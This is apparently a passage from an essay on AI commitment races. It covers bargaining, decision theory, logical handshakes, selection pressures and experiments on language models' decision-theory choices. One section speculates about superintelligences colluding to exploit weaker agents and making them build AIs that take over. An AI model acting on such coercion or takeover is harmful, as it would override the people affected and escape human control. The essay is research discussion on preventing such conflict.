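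The model doesn't assume that the agents follow any particular decision theory, maximize expected utility, or reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni leaves out equilibrium because Bob may prefer not to find out what Alice will do. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, a fight leaves both with nothing, and Alice's program demands 80 from anyone who looked at her commitments before making his own. If Bob looks first, he gets 20. If he commits to demanding 60 without looking, he gets 60 when her demand is compatible with his and nothing otherwise. He expects to get more by not looking if he thinks the chance of compatibility is above one-third.

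Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash. But Alice's program can demand more from programs that do this, so he faces the same choice again. If both agents decide not to look and both are too optimistic, they clash. A renegotiation program avoids this problem better than a program that simply lowers its demand, because it can withhold the fallback from an opponent who demands more to take advantage of it.

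The model simplifies real bargaining by assuming that all commitments are credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no explicit role. DiGiovanni doesn't expect imperfect credibility or private information to change which remedies are most promising. DiGiovanni favors leaving the choice of demands to more capable AI systems, while making sure that safe fallbacks are available before those systems commit.

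## Whether highly capable agents would reach compatible policies

DiGiovanni would leave the choice of demands to AI systems more capable than today's. Leaving it to them is safer if they tend to make compatible demands. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether they would.

The prediction that superintelligent agents will coordinate can mean several things. It can mean that they will all follow the same decision theory, that they will be updateless to the same degree and about the same kinds of facts, or that they will have the same priors. It can also mean that they will reach Pareto-optimal outcomes.

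Agents can share a decision theory, a degree of updatelessness and a prior and still choose incompatible policies. The two drivers who each saw a 2 percent chance that the other would commit could have shared all three, and they still crashed. Compatible policies don't require agreement on those three either. If an updateless Alice dares and a causal Bob gives way, she gets 0 and he gets −1, and neither could do better without making the other worse off.

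### Would capable agents find a solution?

Yudkowsky expects sane agents to stay out of commitment races by sometimes refusing unfair demands, and he expects the correct version of this reasoning to work in other games too.

He came to his decision theory through a similar suspicion. Standard theory implied that two perfectly rational superintelligences that knew all about each other would have to defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and he doubted this. He recommends the same doubt about any theory in which one player gets $9 out of $10 because it committed first, especially if that player has less computing power.

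This gives capable agents a motive to look for a better way to decide, but it doesn't show that they would find one. Dai didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory, even one as informal as his own original descriptions of UDT 1.1 and UDT 2. He thought the solution might instead look like every agent trying to win the race as cleverly as possible, or a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't resolve the underlying problem either. He had meant to describe properties a solution must have.

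Kokotajlo is more optimistic about how well agents will do than about finding a good decision theory. He accepts that there may be no simple rule, like causal, evidential or updateless decision theory, that does well among many different agents who learn about each other and rewrite themselves. Most humans might outperform the best such rule. But a wise person with good tools also has a way of making decisions, and can consult these theories without obeying any of them. If Kokotajlo is right, capable agents could coordinate well without agreeing on a decision theory.

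He expects highly capable agents to reach compatible policies for several reasons. AI systems can study history to learn which ideas of fairness have worked among people from different cultures. They can also put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until they understand commitment races better. The agents most prone to races are "consequentialists" in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, meaning that they ignore how their options came about. He thinks an agent that understands the problem will want to stop being one, and that AI systems are unlikely to start out that way unless someone builds them to.

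Bullying also works less well when more victims fight back. Suppose nobody else in Chicken has committed, but a share f of drivers would crash into anyone who did. Committing to dare then gives Alice −10f and waiting gives her −0.5, so committing is worse than waiting once f passes 5 percent. A small minority of firm drivers can therefore protect everyone, provided that would-be bullies know how many there are, since a driver whose prior puts f at 2 percent will still commit.

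Dai found human behavior less encouraging. People give in to empty threats, and governments negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better at resisting threats, and they would face threats unlike any in human history. Dai could imagine a top tier of superintelligences that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else.

Kokotajlo compared this to rule by human elites, which is usually bearable. Dai answered that human exploiters need their workers alive and not too unhappy, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo agreed that AI systems that defer to people would handle threats about as well as people do. He still expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans overall, but he isn't confident enough to stop working on the problem.

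The world that Dai describes might leave no mutual gain unused, since exploitation can be perfectly efficient. A prediction that superintelligences won't waste resources on conflict is therefore not enough to reassure someone about the future.

### Logical handshakes

In the discussion of Soto's 2024 essay, one commenter described how agents might avoid a race. Each agent studies the others' programs, looks for a joint policy that is good for everyone, and plays its part if it expects the others to play theirs. LessWrong writers call this a logical handshake because the agents reach agreement by reasoning about each other, without needing to exchange messages. Alice and Bob might agree to use a shared random signal to choose which of them swerves, a policy worth −0.5 to each.

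Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other come closest to a working example. But Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, considers the existing models too limited or unrealistic to settle the question. He interprets the simplest of these programs as playing an imaginary repeated game using grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and never cooperates again after that. As in any repeated game, the players still need a way to reach the same good equilibrium.

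A handshake also requires Alice to think about Bob, and a commitment race gives her a reason not to. If she attempts a handshake, she gets −1 if Bob has already committed and she gives way, and −0.5 if he is attempting one too. These are the payoffs for waiting in the version of Chicken where each driver either commits or waits. As before, she will commit without attempting a handshake if she puts the chance that Bob has committed below 1 in 19.

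The commenter proposed that if a handshake fails and Alice discovers that Bob has committed to daring, she should dare often enough that he would have done better to shake hands. Always giving way would invite such commitments, so the commenter thought that agents should treat the choice of a decision theory as a strategic move.

Soto replied that this depends on the agents' priors. If they start out confident enough that the others will do their part, or if thinking about the joint policy seems safe and the gains look large, they will think it through and carry it out. With other priors, they may stop thinking before they work it out. He also asked why Alice's insistence on her idea of fairness should persuade Bob, who might have resolved to punish ideas of fairness that differ too much from his. Even so, he thought handshakes between agents that interact directly might be among the more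 likely forms of coordination.

### Separate veils of ignorance

Agents could more easily find the same joint policy if they all reasoned behind the same veil of ignorance. With the same prior and the same veil, they would all agree on which policy is best for an agent that might turn out to be any of them.

Demski points out that an agent behind its own veil of ignorance can't tell which veils other agents have chosen. Economists often assume a common prior, which means that players start with the same probabilities and disagree only because they have since learned different things. Demski accepts this assumption for one agent coordinating with itself, but sees no good reason to make it for separate agents whose veils hide their shared experience.

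Alice, for instance, might ignore only which driver she is, and conclude that a coin should decide who swerves. Bob might also ignore how urgent each driver's errand is, and conclude that the driver with the less urgent errand should swerve. If the coin favors Alice but Bob's errand is more urgent, neither swerves, even though each has followed an impartial rule. To avoid this, they would have to find out what the other was ignoring, which means looking past their own veils.

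In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn what to expect by playing the game many times or by imagining that they do. Demski concludes that "UDT can't dance with its eyes closed," meaning that it can't coordinate with other players without some way of learning what to expect from them.

This is an argument against assuming that agents will share priors, or know that they do. It doesn't show that they will choose different decision theories. A firm policy of accepting several kinds of fair outcome might also work despite different priors. The argument seems stronger for superintelligences from different planets than for AI systems that a few companies have trained on much the same text. Those AI systems might have similar priors, though they would still need evidence of this before relying on it.

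### Soto's estimates

More intelligent agents should understand each other better, all else being equal, but Soto points out that the agents they need to understand are also becoming more intelligent. The value of a superintelligence's commitments depends mostly on how other superintelligences think and react. As it learns more game theory, so do they, and their interactions become more complex. It could easily predict any human driver and still be as unsure about other superintelligences as Alice is about Bob.

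So coordination with equals won't necessarily get easier as everyone becomes more capable. It might get easier for other reasons, such as better ways for agents to prove to each other how their programs will behave.

Soto also doubts that agents would agree on which facts to ignore, since their priors may differ and an agent's choice may depend on what it happened to think about first. He expects a newly started AI to be in much the same position as people are in now. A few commitments would look clearly good and a few clearly bad, and the AI would have to judge the rest without thinking about them for too long.

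He put rough numbers on several predictions taken together:

- Most superintelligences will converge on the same clearly specified level of updatelessness.
- That level will be high.
- They will all be able to step behind approximately the same veil of ignorance, and so trade with agents they never interact with.
- In direct dealings, they will easily reach Pareto-optimal outcomes from the start, without falling into commitment races.

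Soto thought this was unlikely (below 50 percent) and denied that it looked very likely (above 80 percent).

He didn't make clear whether the figures apply to each prediction or to all of them together. If four independent predictions each have a 70 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all four do is only 24 percent. Someone could therefore expect each prediction to come true and still put the whole list well below 50 percent. The last prediction is also demanding, since agents that don't coordinate easily at first might manage it later.

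If agents end up with slightly incompatible policies, the damage depends on how they respond when their demands overlap. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* considers two agents that commit to shares of a pie without looking at each other's commitments. An agent that demands 51 percent leaves 49 percent for the other. It destroys anything the other takes beyond that, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If both demand 51 percent under this rule, each ends up with 47 percent.

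The same rule applies to larger demands. If both agents demand d percent, each gets a share x, where x = (100 − d) − ½(d − x), so x = 200 − 3d. The last column shows the waste if they used Yudkowsky's random refusals instead.

| Each demands | Each gets | Pie destroyed | Average waste with random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% | 4% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 33% |
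| 65% | 5% | 90% | 46% |

Under either rule, agents that nearly agree lose little. The essay's author expects superintelligences to anticipate each other's biases well enough to keep the overlap small, and still believed this after finding a flaw in the rest of the argument. But losses grow quickly as the demands diverge, and the agents must also adopt compatible rules for handling the overlap. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a similar problem with safe Pareto improvements, since the parties may prefer different ones.

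### What selection would favor

Agents could also become alike because training or competition eliminates the others. Soto compares a strongly updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on being right. The gambler in this example can bet at even odds on a coin that wins 60 percent of the time. Staking everything each round maximizes expected wealth, but the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6 percent. Under the Kelly rule, the gambler instead stakes 20 percent of their money each round, and their wealth typically grows by about 2 percent a round.

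An updateless agent that always dares because it expects others to give way does very well if it is right and very badly if it is wrong. An updateful agent gives up bargaining power but avoids crashes, so it may survive longer.

The size of the stakes matters. Suppose Alice meets a long series of drivers, a share p of whom always dare while the rest predict her policy perfectly. She loses some fraction of her current wealth when she gives way and ten times as much when she crashes. Always daring maximizes her expected wealth whenever p is below 10 percent. But her typical wealth in the long run depends on the average logarithm of the factor by which each encounter changes her wealth, and always daring maximizes that average only when p is below a lower threshold.

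| Cost of giving way | Cost of a crash | Always daring does better in the long run if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 7.4% |
| 9% | 90% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |

The two standards nearly agree when the stakes are small. But if a crash destroys everything a driver has, a driver who always dares will eventually lose it all, no matter how rare reckless drivers are.

Soto also gives a reason to expect the opposite result, which is that updateful agents may lose most of their resources to exploitation. A driver who gives up 5 percent of what he has left at every meeting has less than 1 percent of his original resources after 100 meetings. Soto leaves open which effect would be stronger in AI training, in conflicts on Earth or in conflicts between galaxies.

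Economists have studied a related question using models in which players act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to Maximize If You Must* that in almost every game a player can gain from wanting something slightly different from its actual payoff, because opponents who see this will adjust their play.

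In the mineral water market, one firm's manager might value each sale at θ more than the profit it brings in, and the rival might know this. If the rival cares only about profit, the firm earns the most when θ is 3. It then sells 6 units and earns 18, the same as if it had moved first. But if both managers can come to value sales this way, θ settles at 2.4 for each. Each firm then sells 4.8 units and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if both cared only about profit. If just one firm went back to caring only about profit, it would earn even less, 10.24.

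Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed every possible preference and got a more hopeful result. When players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that players would not earn more if they all switched to some other strategy. In Chicken, the efficient outcome is mutual swerving. Newcomers who are indifferent between all their actions can invade a population with any worse outcome, because they can act as its members do when they meet them and play the better outcome when they recognize one another.

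When players can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium. In a single population of drivers, each would then dare with probability 1/19.

Selection can therefore favor commitment-like dispositions when others can observe them, but the effect on the group varies. The firms in the water market could differ only in their taste for sales, and they competed away part of their profits. Such waste can't last when the full range of preferences is possible, including ones that let players recognize and reward their own kind. Both models also assume that players who meet find an equilibrium given their preferences, so they leave out the main danger in a commitment race, which is that two agents clash because each has misjudged the other.

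### Tests of AI models

Training can similarly select among a language model's ways of reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that scored well. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each copy 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gained 2 and the other copy lost 1.

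The experimenters scored each answer against the other answers in its group of 16. If a share c of those answers cooperate, cooperating earns 2c − 1 on average and defecting earns 2c. Defection always scores one point more, so training reinforced it, even though answers earn more when all cooperate than when all defect. This matches the economists' result for hidden preferences, since no answer could depend on the disposition that produced another.

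After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Training on particular games changed the model's answers to abstract questions. The experimenters caution that ordinary training would probably apply weaker, noisier pressure, which developers might easily override.

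Other results point toward evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses the same benchmark, which Oesterheld and others published in 2024. Models that were better at working out what each theory recommends agreed more with the evidential answers, and agreement also rose when models spent more computation on a question.

This is some evidence that capable models converge on a decision theory, but the benchmark only compares causal with evidential answers. Cooper examined 17 questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, updateful evidential, updateless evidential and functional decision theory all give the same answer. Updateful and updateless theories give different answers on only 2, so Opus 4.7's departures from the evidential answer are little evidence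 of how updateless it is.

When the Kimi experimenters asked other models which theory they preferred, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials. But two agents that endorse this theory can still have different priors or ignore different facts.

The agreement may also come from similar training. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. Its suggested explanations include the models' training text, the preferences of human raters, and the possibility that one-boxing is correct. If the training text is responsible, the result is weak evidence about superintelligences that developed elsewhere, though the shared tendency could help AI systems trained on the same text coordinate with each other.

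Two of the seven models switched to taking both boxes when the large prize shrank from $1 million to $1,001. They could have done so without changing their decision theory. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so an evidential or updateless agent should switch too.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) examined both how models reason and what they do. Nine models played a one-off prisoner's dilemma and were told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and never at 100 percent, and the older GPT-4o chose more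 or less at random throughout.

Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that captures much of this behavior. A player considering a switch from strategy s to s′ assumes that a similar player will make the same switch with probability b. A strategy s is an equilibrium for two players if, for every alternative s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s).

Here u is a player's payoff, with the player's own strategy listed first. When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players must choose whichever shared strategy is best for both. In Chicken, a driver expects −10b if she switches from swerving to always daring, compared with −0.5 if she keeps swerving, so any b above 5 percent deters her. This fits the finding that similarity scores changed the models' behavior in Chicken mostly when the scores were low.

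Reasoning of this kind could lead agents to compatible policies without a handshake or a shared veil, but only if both use it. Kimi K2.6 was one of the six models that cooperated with similar players. If it met GPT 5.4 mini and both learned they were 90 percent similar, Kimi would cooperate and GPT would defect.
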